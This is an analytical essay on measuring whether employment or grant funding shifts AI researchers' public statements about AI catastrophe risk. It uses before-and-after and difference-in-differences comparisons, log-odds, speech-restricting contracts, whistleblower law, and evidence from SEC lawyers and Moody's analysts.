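# Career moves and funding changes as natural experiments on researchers' AI risk views

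## The question and the basic before-and-after comparison

AI researchers disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Many who speak publicly about the risk are paid by organisations with a stake in the answer. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others live on grants from philanthropists who fund them because they think AI is dangerous. Researchers who depend on philanthropists are accused of overstating the danger because their funders reward alarm, while those who depend on labs are accused of playing it down because the labs reward reassurance. When a researcher changes employer or funder, anybody can compare what they said about risk before and after the move, and the comparison bears on both accusations.

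A prominent version of the alarm accusation comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump on AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of AI-risk groups to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, replied that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. The accusation surged again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more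 than 10,000 tweets from that month's attacks on people who warn about AI. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some had no known ties. Johnston also acknowledged that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

Interested parties also make the reassurance accusation. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a philanthropic fund, warns that labs "may downplay important catastrophic risks" to promote their products. The fund wants donors to pay for researchers outside the labs, so it gains if donors believe the warning.

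Some critics think the labs profit from alarm. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to bad scientific news by calling for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, talk up hypothetical future dangers instead. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects all the motives that critics suggest: advertising the product's power, distracting from present harms, and winning regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. Because of this dispute, nobody can assume in advance whether a lab salary makes researchers more or less inclined to see AI as risky.

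### Why comparing the two groups fails

Comparing lab employees' average estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe with that of grant-funded researchers can't show which group's views have been distorted by its funding. Suppose the lab employees average 10% and the grantees 30%. Salaries could have lowered the lab employees' estimates, or grants could have raised the grantees'. To tell which, we would need to know the true risk, and nobody does, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

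The gap could also appear if money influenced nobody, because people choose employers who share their views. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Employers also choose people for their views. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could accept dangers that nearly all its staff would reject, for example by hiring people who already hold convenient beliefs. A grantmaker can do the same by backing applicants who are already worried.

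Finding no gap between academic and industry researchers would not settle the question either. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which the figure for worry about existential risk was 3% in both groups. Alexander treats a similar lack of difference as evidence against a corporate plot, citing a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. (The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results.) But if labs attract unusually worried people and then make them less worried, the two groups could report similar views even though money has a large effect. The groups also overlap. Alexander counts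 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the unaffiliated experts, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

Sacks's own evidence has the same weakness on a larger scale. He cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money." But the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropic funding, and those differences could also explain the gap.

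### Comparing a person with their earlier self

A within-person comparison avoids part of this problem. It compares one person's risk claims, meaning their dated public statements about how likely or how serious harm from AI is, at two or more times. A gloomy temperament that was there before the new job and remains after it cannot explain a change in those claims. Neither can the person's training or the opinion they started with.

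In symbols, a claim is *a* + *r* + *b* + *e*. Here *a* is whatever is fixed about the person, and *r* is whatever moves everyone's opinion at that date (new models, accidents, and any real change in the danger). The effect of the job is *b*, which is zero before the move, and *e* is noise, such as a careless phrase or a rounded number. Subtracting the earlier claim from the later one removes *a* and leaves the change in *r*, plus *b*, plus noise.

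Alexander makes an informal argument of this kind about Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he worked mainly on safety. This is good evidence that owning a company did not create his concern. It is weaker evidence that the company has had no effect on what he says, because nobody has measured whether his warnings grew or shrank relative to those of a similar person without a company. Alexander also chose his cases from leaders who give warnings today, so his list would leave out an executive who worried in 2013 and later went quiet.

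The before-and-after comparison captures the effects of everything that changes along with the job. A new lab employee gets a salary and shares, but also new colleagues, access to unreleased models, and perhaps a contract that restricts what they may say in public. Any of these could change what they say about AI risk. If internal test results reassured someone, their statements before and after the move would look the same as if the shares had caused the change.

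Fixed traits can also bias the comparison, because they cancel out only if their influence stays constant. For example, an engineer and a philosopher can start from the same risk estimate but react differently to the same new AI model because their training differs.

### What would count as a natural experiment

A natural experiment, in the strict sense, is an event outside a person's control that changes their circumstances much as random assignment would. The event must also be unrelated to people's views and to how those views were already changing. If a lab had 100 equally good applicants for 50 posts and drew lots, what the losers later said about AI risk would show what the winners would have said without the job.

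Most career moves do not, as they stand, meet the definition of a natural experiment, because people choose them. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was gambling with people's lives, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. His opinion changed before his finances did, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute his alarm to the loss of his shares. The same problem applies to Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI mainly because they were dissatisfied with its attitude to safety.

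Some funding shocks come closer to random assignment, such as the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that ranks AI among the gravest dangers. Grantees did not choose when FTX collapsed, but its donors had not picked grantees at random, so the people who lost funding may have differed from those who never had FTX funding.

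### Difference-in-differences and log-odds

Without random assignment, a researcher can still try to remove *r*, the part of the change that everyone shares, with a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change among movers (people who change employer or funder in the period) and subtracts the change among comparable stayers (people who do not). Economists have used such comparisons to study financial regulators who go to work for the firms they once oversaw.

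In an invented example, a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% joins a frontier lab, and a year later puts it at 10%. A comparable researcher who stays at a university also starts at 20%, but a year later says 15%.

| | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joiner | 20% | 10% | −10 | −0.81 |
| Stayer | 20% | 15% | −5 | −0.35 |
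| Joiner minus stayer | | | −5 | −0.46 |

The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), where *p* is the stated probability. At 20% the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the logarithm is about −1.39. At 10% it is about −2.20, so the joiner's change is −0.81. The column uses log-odds because moves from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, although the first doubles the estimate and the second hardly changes it. In log-odds the moves are about 0.70 and 0.04. An answer of "zero" has no log-odds, and neither does "I'm very worried" unless it is first converted to a number.

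The −0.46 means that the joiner's stated odds ended at about 63% of what they would have been had the joiner moved in step with the stayer. The method is attractive here because the calculation does not use the true risk. For the same reason, the result cannot show that 10% is too low. The joiner's earlier estimate of 20% may have been too high, and working at the lab may have corrected the error.

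The −0.46 figure also does not show that money caused the drop, or that the joiner's private belief changed along with the public claim. One pair of people is too few to estimate the noise. People tend to give round numbers, and if the stayer had rounded down to 10%, the whole effect would have disappeared.

We can read the number as an effect of joining only if, without the move, the joiner's views would have changed as much as the stayer's. Econometricians call this the parallel trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences? (2022)*, a review of the method, gives two general reasons to doubt it. Something else may have changed for only one group over the same period, and trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another.

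The choice of scale can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose instead that the joiner goes from 40% to 30% while the stayer goes from 10% to 5%. The difference in percentage points is again −5, which makes joining look reassuring. In log-odds, the joiner has fallen by 0.44 and the stayer by 0.75, so the difference is about +0.31. On that scale, the joiner has become *more* alarmed relative to the stayer. *Patterns of Effects and Sensitivity Analysis for Differences-in-Differences (2019)* gives a similar example, in which taking logarithms removes most of an apparent effect.

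*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form? (2020)* shows that parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves order if and only if a similar condition holds for the entire distribution of outcomes people would have had without the treatment, not just for the average. Random assignment guarantees this condition, but when assignment is not as good as random, it is often a strong assumption. Choosing stayers who start from the same figure as the mover offers more modest protection. If both start at 20% and the mover ends lower than the stayers, the difference is negative on any scale that preserves order, though its size still depends on the scale.

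### The events and the funders

Five kinds of event change who pays a researcher: joining a frontier lab, leaving one, founding a company, gaining a grant and losing one. The accusations imply different changes in the researcher's risk claims after such an event, relative to the claims of researchers whose funding source stayed the same.

| Event | If lab money rewards reassurance | If philanthropic money rewards alarm | If labs profit from alarm |
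|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a frontier lab | Less alarm | No change, unless the person gives up a grant | More alarm |
| Leaving a frontier lab | More alarm | No change, unless a grant pays for the next job | Less alarm |
| Founding an AI company | Less alarm | No change, unless the person gives up a grant | More alarm |
| Gaining a philanthropic grant | No change | More alarm | No change |
| Losing a philanthropic grant | No change | Less alarm | No change |

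The exceptions matter because researchers often move directly from one side to the other. Alexander mentions Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI and started nonprofits concerned with AI risk. If a person becomes more alarmed after moving from a lab to a grant-funded nonprofit, either the loss of lab money or the gain of philanthropic money could explain the change, so the move can't be used to separate the two accusations. A grant that starts or ends while the person keeps the same employer is more informative.

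The main funders are labs, which pay salaries and equity; investors, who back new companies; universities and governments, which also employ researchers; and philanthropies. The largest philanthropic funder here is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and nearly all of that came from the Facebook fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs and which has given $150 million since 2019.

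Lab money and philanthropic money are less separate than the accusations suggest. Open Philanthropy has paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Roytburg noted. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and TNW expects the next large wave of donations to come from shares in the two labs. Someone living on a grant from an Anthropic shareholder has a funder who may want the danger taken seriously and also wants the share price to stay high.

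Even the date of a funding change can be hard to determine. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Nonprofits often book a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, so Redwood's researchers may have felt no change despite the apparent loss of support. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million.

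## Public claims, private beliefs and restrictions on speech

The before-and-after comparison uses researchers' public statements because nobody can observe their beliefs. If a researcher's claims change after a move, the researcher may have changed their mind. But they may also have become more or less willing to state the same belief, gained or lost permission to state it, or answered a different question. The same pair of statements can therefore fit either the charge that money corrupted the researcher's judgement or the charge that it bought their silence.

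### Four reasons a claim can change

Take again the invented researcher who went from 20% to 10% after joining a frontier lab.

The researcher may have changed their mind. If so, they would also answer 10% where the employer can't see it, such as in an anonymous survey. But the survey would not show whether test results or shares had changed their mind.

Or the researcher may still believe 20% but not want to embarrass colleagues by saying so, in which case the anonymous answer would stay at 20%. Jacob Coxon alleged something similar when he resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, the labs' public statements understate their leaders' alarm, whereas critics who call the warnings marketing would expect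 them to exaggerate it. But Coxon had just quit in protest, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations.

A contract may also forbid the researcher to say 20%. The best evidence for this explanation comes from a change in the rules on a known date. If people start to speak when a ban ends, and nothing else has happened to change their beliefs, the ban was probably keeping them quiet.

Finally, the 20% may have referred to any catastrophe this century and the 10% to human extinction within ten years, in which case the researcher's view may not have changed. Wording alone can have a large effect. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specifically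 mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI, although naming one cause should, if anything, lower the estimate. The gap is 0.75 in log-odds, almost as large as the invented researcher's change from 20% to 10%.

A researcher can give very different answers about AI risk at nearly the same time, depending on the question. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online reported. Anyone who compared the first answer with a later one about existing models would wrongly record a sharp drop in concern.

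### What an employer gains from each type of claim

Claims about AI risk come in at least four types: how likely extinction or an AI takeover is, when powerful AI will arrive, whether a lab's own safeguards are adequate, and whether to support a slowdown. An employer can benefit from alarm about one and reassurance about another.

Critics disagree about whether a lab gains from reassuring or alarming people about the probability of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Unless a study chooses in advance which of these incentives to test, any rise or fall in alarm will confirm one of the critics' accusations.

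Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are hard to interpret for a different reason. A lab that is raising money gains if investors expect powerful systems soon, but an early date also alarms anyone who thinks safety research needs more time. An employee who moves their forecast from 2035 to 2029 may be helping the lab raise money, warning about risk, or both.

A lab has much less to gain when its staff describe its safeguards as inadequate. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to act as its developers intend. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A critic could call even these admissions hype, since they imply that the product is very powerful,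 but hype is a poor explanation for reports of concrete failures, such as a skipped test or a broken promise. Under both accounts of the lab's interest, employees would keep quiet about such failures, so reports of them give the clearest test.

The prediction for a slowdown depends on who would slow down and on the date. A lab that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, while a slowdown that binds every lab could protect the leaders. The date matters because the labs' own positions change. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown on 12 September 2026. An Anthropic employee who called for a slowdown after that was agreeing with the chief executive. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic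 in pledging to slow development and paused training of its most capable models.

The table gives predictions that a study could adopt. The first two columns of predictions are about people who join a lab, and the last is about people who gain a philanthropic grant.

| Type of claim | Joins a lab, if lab money rewards reassurance | Joins a lab, if labs profit from alarm | Gains a grant, if philanthropic money rewards alarm |
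|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction or takeover | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Date of powerful AI | Unclear | Earlier | Earlier |
| Concrete failures in the employer's safeguards (for grantees, in any lab's) | Fewer mentions | Fewer mentions | More mentions |
| Slowdown by the employer alone (for grantees, by any one lab) | Less support | Less support | More support |
| Slowdown by all labs | Less support | More support | More support |

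Some of these entries are debatable. For example, a grantee who says that catastrophe is certain gives donors little reason to pay for research, so a funder's interest in alarm may be limited. Researchers must publish whatever predictions they adopt before they read the statements. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that a lab employee's alarm was marketing, or that a grantee's optimism was a pitch for more funding.

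### Turning statements into data

A single post often contains several claims. Hubinger's included an estimate of extinction risk, an admission that Anthropic lacks a plan, and a statement that the company is trying its best. One alarm score for the whole post would combine a criticism of the employer with a defence of it, so coders should record each claim separately, with its exact wording, date, outcome, time horizon and any conditions.

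Many claims are ranges or bounds instead of single numbers. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, has described the probability that AI destroys humanity's future as "double-digit". That covers 10% to 99%, and Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" covers 10% to 100%. Replacing these intervals with their midpoints would attribute to both men an estimate of about 55% that neither gave.

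Intervals can still show the direction of a change if they do not overlap. If someone's estimate goes from "double-digit" to 5%, it has fallen by at least 0.75 in log-odds, the difference between 10%, the lowest double-digit figure, and 5%. But if it goes from "double-digit" to "greater than 10 percent", it may have risen or fallen a lot.

Subtracting a stayer's change from a joiner's can make a seemingly safe conclusion uncertain. Suppose a joiner says "10% to 20%" before the move and "5% to 10%" after it, while a stayer goes from 20% to 15%. In log-odds, the joiner's change lies between −1.56 and 0 and the stayer's is −0.35, so the difference lies between −1.21 and +0.35. Although both ends of the joiner's range halved, we can't tell whether the joiner's estimate fell by more than the stayer's.

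When someone describes a risk without giving a number, we need a wide interval to represent the probability they have in mind. Marks's statement that AI "could cause human extinction" is compatible with any probability above zero. Researchers might treat "a serious chance" as 5% to 50%, provided that they fix this range before coding and check whether other ranges change the result. People use such phrases differently, but that matters less when we compare each person's statements over time, as long as the person keeps using a phrase in the same way.

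Claims with different time horizons are harder to compare. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year and 41% over fifty years, so a researcher who said "40% over fifty years" at a university and "10% over ten years" at a lab would hardly have changed their view. But Hubinger, for example, thinks the risk is low now and could soon grow, so a constant rate would misrepresent him. It is safer to compare only claims with the same horizon, or to use the fact that the risk over fifty years can't be smaller than the risk over the first ten. The same phrase can also cover different years, because "the next decade" ended in 2030 for someone speaking in 2020 and ends in 2036 for someone speaking now.

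Public estimates also describe different outcomes. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction alongside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so Amodei's estimate of extinction could be anything up to 25%. Some claims are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. That sentence doesn't include a probability that anyone will build it that way.

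The people who code the statements should not know who made them, when, or for which employer. A coder who thinks that lab funding makes researchers reassuring, or that philanthropic funding makes them alarmed, will see that effect in "Anthropic is trying its best" or in a grantee's warning. An assistant can replace company names with neutral labels and remove the names of AI models, because those would reveal the date to within months. Two coders should then work independently, and the study should report how often they agree.

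### Silence

Some researchers stop talking about AI risk after they change jobs. Dropping them from the sample would bias the results unless their silence were unrelated to what they would have said.

Suppose that ten researchers who all say 20% join a lab. Five become less worried and say 10%. The other five become more worried and believe 40%, but say nothing because they fear for their jobs. A study of the five who speak would find a fall of 0.81 in log-odds, although the average across all ten has risen by 0.09. Similarly, if grantees who become less worried keep quiet to avoid displeasing their funder, a study would overstate how alarmed grantees are.

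A careful study would therefore treat silence as a result and count how often each person speaks about risk before and after the move. It would also replace missing views with very high and very low risk estimates to check whether the conclusion still holds, which it usually won't if half the sample is missing. New employees may also go quiet because they are busy and have less time to write.

### Contracts and communications rules

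The best-documented restriction is the one OpenAI placed on departing employees. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company's exit papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the passage of Piper's report quoted in Willison (2024), former employees could not even acknowledge the agreement. If they refused to sign it, or broke it, they could lose all their vested equity, the shares they already owned.

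OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on some of the documents containing the provisions, which made it harder to believe that executives had not known about them. A threat to take back equity can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

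Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the promise not to disparage the company, except where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and said it would drop the language from future exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

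People who had already left thus gained permission to speak on a known date that none of them individually chose, while their employer stayed the same. Comparing their claims before and after that date would isolate the effect of permission better than most career moves could, though not completely, because the scandal also gave former staff a new reason to speak and the release made their shares safer.

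The release did not end confidentiality agreements. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risk and their right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little detail in the accompanying allegations and suggested that other agreements may have kept the signatories from saying more. A confidentiality agreement covers information rather than opinions. A former employee may be free to estimate the risk at 20% but not to describe the test result behind that estimate, so the public claim looks less well supported than the private belief is.

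Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Carlsmith negotiated his own terms for public writing before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He can therefore publish an estimate of the probability of extinction without approval, so the need for permission, like the employer's interest,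 depends on the type of claim. Carlsmith also acknowledged that informal social pressure can distort what employees say even when the formal rules are generous.

A pseudonymous account describes much tighter control at DeepMind. Its author claims to have worked in the lab's communications and policy organisation from 2018, and says staff there told researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The author blames middle managers, not the lab's leaders, and says months of internal argument loosened the guidance. This is one unidentified person's recollection, but if it is accurate, researchers who stayed at DeepMind could have begun to sound more worried only because the guidance changed. Anyone who used these stayers as a comparison group would then mistake the effect of the new guidance for a general shift in opinion.

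A dispute over DeepMind's contracts became public in November 2026. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, reported that some London staff have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave. Google says that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires. Staff want it to delete the clause from existing contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce it.

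*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how, despite the clause, the engineer Sofia Liguori publicly criticised Google's work for Israel and the US military before an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the ban on leavers. People who speak under such a threat are probably more upset, or more willing to take risks, than colleagues who keep quiet.

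### Whistleblower law

The law now protects some warnings from lab employees, but mostly not the public warnings that a study could collect. California's SB 53, whose whistleblower rules have applied since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a catastrophic danger and from using contracts to prevent the disclosure. According to the text on FindLaw, the permitted recipients are the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists, social media or the public.

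LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out further limits. For dangers that break no law, the statute covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors. The danger must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company only $10,000 per violation, although an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages.

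No equivalent federal law existed in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) reviewed the proposals in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the most serious AI risks are not illegal. In their view, the strongest bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law.

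An employee who reports a concern to the Attorney General but says nothing in public looks the same in a collection of public claims as an employee with no concerns. Better legal protection could therefore make lab staff seem less concerned if it leads them to report privately instead of posting online.

### Staff who stated high risk while employed

Hubinger and Marks posted publicly under their own names while Anthropic employed them and was preparing to sell shares. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. Their posts are good evidence against the strong version of the reassurance accusation, that a lab salary stops people from calling AI extremely dangerous. They also show that senior staff at Anthropic could say that the industry lacks reliable methods for aligning its systems.

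Without earlier claims for comparison, we cannot tell from the posts how the job affected either man. Without the job, Hubinger might have said 30%, or 5%. The two men also do not represent Anthropic's staff, because they volunteered their opinions in response to Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 110 million views. Colleagues who kept quiet may have disagreed or been afraid to speak.

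Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Senior staff usually own more shares, so we would expect the opposite if owning shares simply made people less worried. But senior staff may also know more about unreleased models, and many of Anthropic's earliest recruits were worried about AI before they joined. Marks was giving an impression, not survey results. Coxon's claim that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private suggests that their public statements alone could not confirm that impression.

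## What studies of financial regulators and analysts measured and found

Financial economists have investigated similar accusations since at least the 1970s. Staff often leave organizations such as regulators and credit-rating agencies to work for the firms those organizations oversee, which economists call the revolving door. Critics suspect that people who hope for such a job are lenient toward the firms that might offer it. Economists can test this because regulators and analysts leave a record of decisions about particular firms, and other people often judge the same firms at the same time. People who talk about AI risk leave less of a record, so the methods only partly apply to them.

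### Two predictions about people who hope for a job

The rent-seeking hypothesis, which is the usual suspicion, is that regulators who want to work for banks, or for the lawyers who defend banks, can win their goodwill with a small fine or a dropped charge, or can neglect cases to build up contacts. The rival human capital hypothesis is that firms hire regulators mainly for their knowledge and skill. Ambitious regulators then have a reason to be tough, because fighting a case well demonstrates their ability to future employers.

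Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, turned the human capital argument into a small model of analysts at a credit-rating agency, a company that grades how likely borrowers are to repay. An investment bank cannot see an analyst's ability directly, so it hires anyone whose measured accuracy passes a certain standard. Accuracy depends on ability, effort and luck. Let *C*(*x*) be the cost to the analyst of effort *x*, *p*(*x*) the chance of a job offer, and *G* the gain from the new job. The analyst chooses the effort at which

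*C*′(*x*) = *p*′(*x*) × *G*.

The left side is the burden of slightly more effort. The right side is the extra chance of an offer from that effort, multiplied by the value of the job. A better-paid job therefore leads to more effort. More hiring does too, as long as the chance of an offer is below one half, because extra effort raises that chance most for people close to the standard.

If the bank rewarded flattery instead of accuracy, *x* could stand for flattery, and the same equation would predict more of it. A large pay gap between overseer and industry is therefore compatible with either hypothesis, depending on which conduct the employer rewards.

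The same is true of AI. A researcher who hopes for a job at a frontier lab might play down the lab's faults, or might break its safeguards and publish the method to show skill. Someone who hopes for a philanthropic grant might exaggerate the danger, or might do careful work that finds a particular danger smaller than the funder feared. A researcher who criticizes a lab may therefore still want to work there, and one who publishes a reassuring result may still want a grant.

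### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both hypotheses on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's financial markets. They collected 284 civil cases about misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007 and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. By 2011, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms, and the other 11% had gone elsewhere.

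They used three measures of toughness: how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. Winning was not a useful measure because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that either the SEC or the defendant gave in.

SEC lawyers who later joined private firms were about as tough as the rest, except that they collected more money in cases where the SEC collected any. deHaan and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they looked at where the lawyers went. They scored each law firm by how many times it appeared for the defence in the cases they studied, assuming that firms with more appearances have more use for SEC experience. One more appearance, roughly the step from the middle of the range to the top quarter, was associated with 28% more money in cases with any damages,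 a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

These results slightly favour the human capital hypothesis. The result for chief executives narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. When deHaan and colleagues scored law firms by prestige instead of by SEC work, the link with damages was too weak to distinguish from chance.

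They also found some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who went to specialist firms, those based in Washington, where the SEC has its headquarters, were less likely to handle civil cases that had a parallel criminal case. The other two measures did not differ. Clients of defence firms that employed more former SEC lawyers also paid less, though they faced criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives just as often.

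The SEC does not publish the investigations it drops, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have kept a case from reaching court, and the data would not show it. deHaan and colleagues tried to get round this by looking at scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore. If lawyers usually do favours by dropping cases, they might have to bring weak charges instead in these scandals. The lawyers who went to specialist firms were no softer in these cases, but the test is indirect.

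AI researchers can also do a lab a favour by never writing about its failures. A version of the press-coverage test could help detect this, because nearly everyone in the field comments on some events, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If a researcher usually comments on such events but ignores one that embarrasses a prospective employer, that silence is stronger evidence of a favour than silence from someone who seldom comments.

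Ability could also explain the SEC results. The best lawyers may get both the toughest outcomes and the best jobs, even if the prospect of a job doesn't change how anyone behaves. deHaan and colleagues answer that ability should then have made all the lawyers who left look tougher, not just those who went to specialist firms. They also controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving, and the main results held. But specialist firms are probably the best judges of who is good at SEC work, so they may have picked the best lawyers.

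The study compares leavers with stayers while both still worked for the SEC, so it tests anticipation, meaning that people change their conduct because they expect or want to move. Lawyers who join defence firms stop prosecuting for the SEC, so the study can't be used to measure their toughness after the move or how the new salary affected their judgement.

deHaan and colleagues came closest to a within-person comparison with 15 departing lawyers who had worked on cases both in their last year at the SEC and earlier. Across those lawyers' 54 cases, the last year looked no different. With so few people, even a fairly large change could have gone unnoticed. A comparison that also included lawyers with only one case found that departing lawyers were less likely to charge the chief executive in cases that ended during their last year. The other two measures did not change.

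### Analysts and the firms that later hired them

Credit ratings provide much better data. Kempf linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings issued between 2000 and 2009. The ratings covered securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans, the kind of product at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. About 66 of the analysts (27%) went straight from Moody's to a prestigious investment bank.

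Moody's has a separate team that monitors old ratings and corrects them, so Kempf could measure accuracy without relying on the analyst's own later opinion. The rating scale has 21 steps, from the safest grade to the worst. Kempf counted how many steps the monitoring team had moved each rating after three years, up or down, and averaged the result for each analyst. If the team had moved an analyst's three ratings by zero, two and four steps, the analyst's inaccuracy would be two. Kempf compared analysts only with colleagues who rated the same kind of security in the same half-year, because a housing crash makes every mortgage analyst's ratings look inaccurate.

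Investment banks preferred accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues was 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank, an increase of 5.5 percentage points over an average chance of about 7% in any period. The result also held when Kempf judged ratings by the losses investors eventually suffered, which the monitoring team could not influence.

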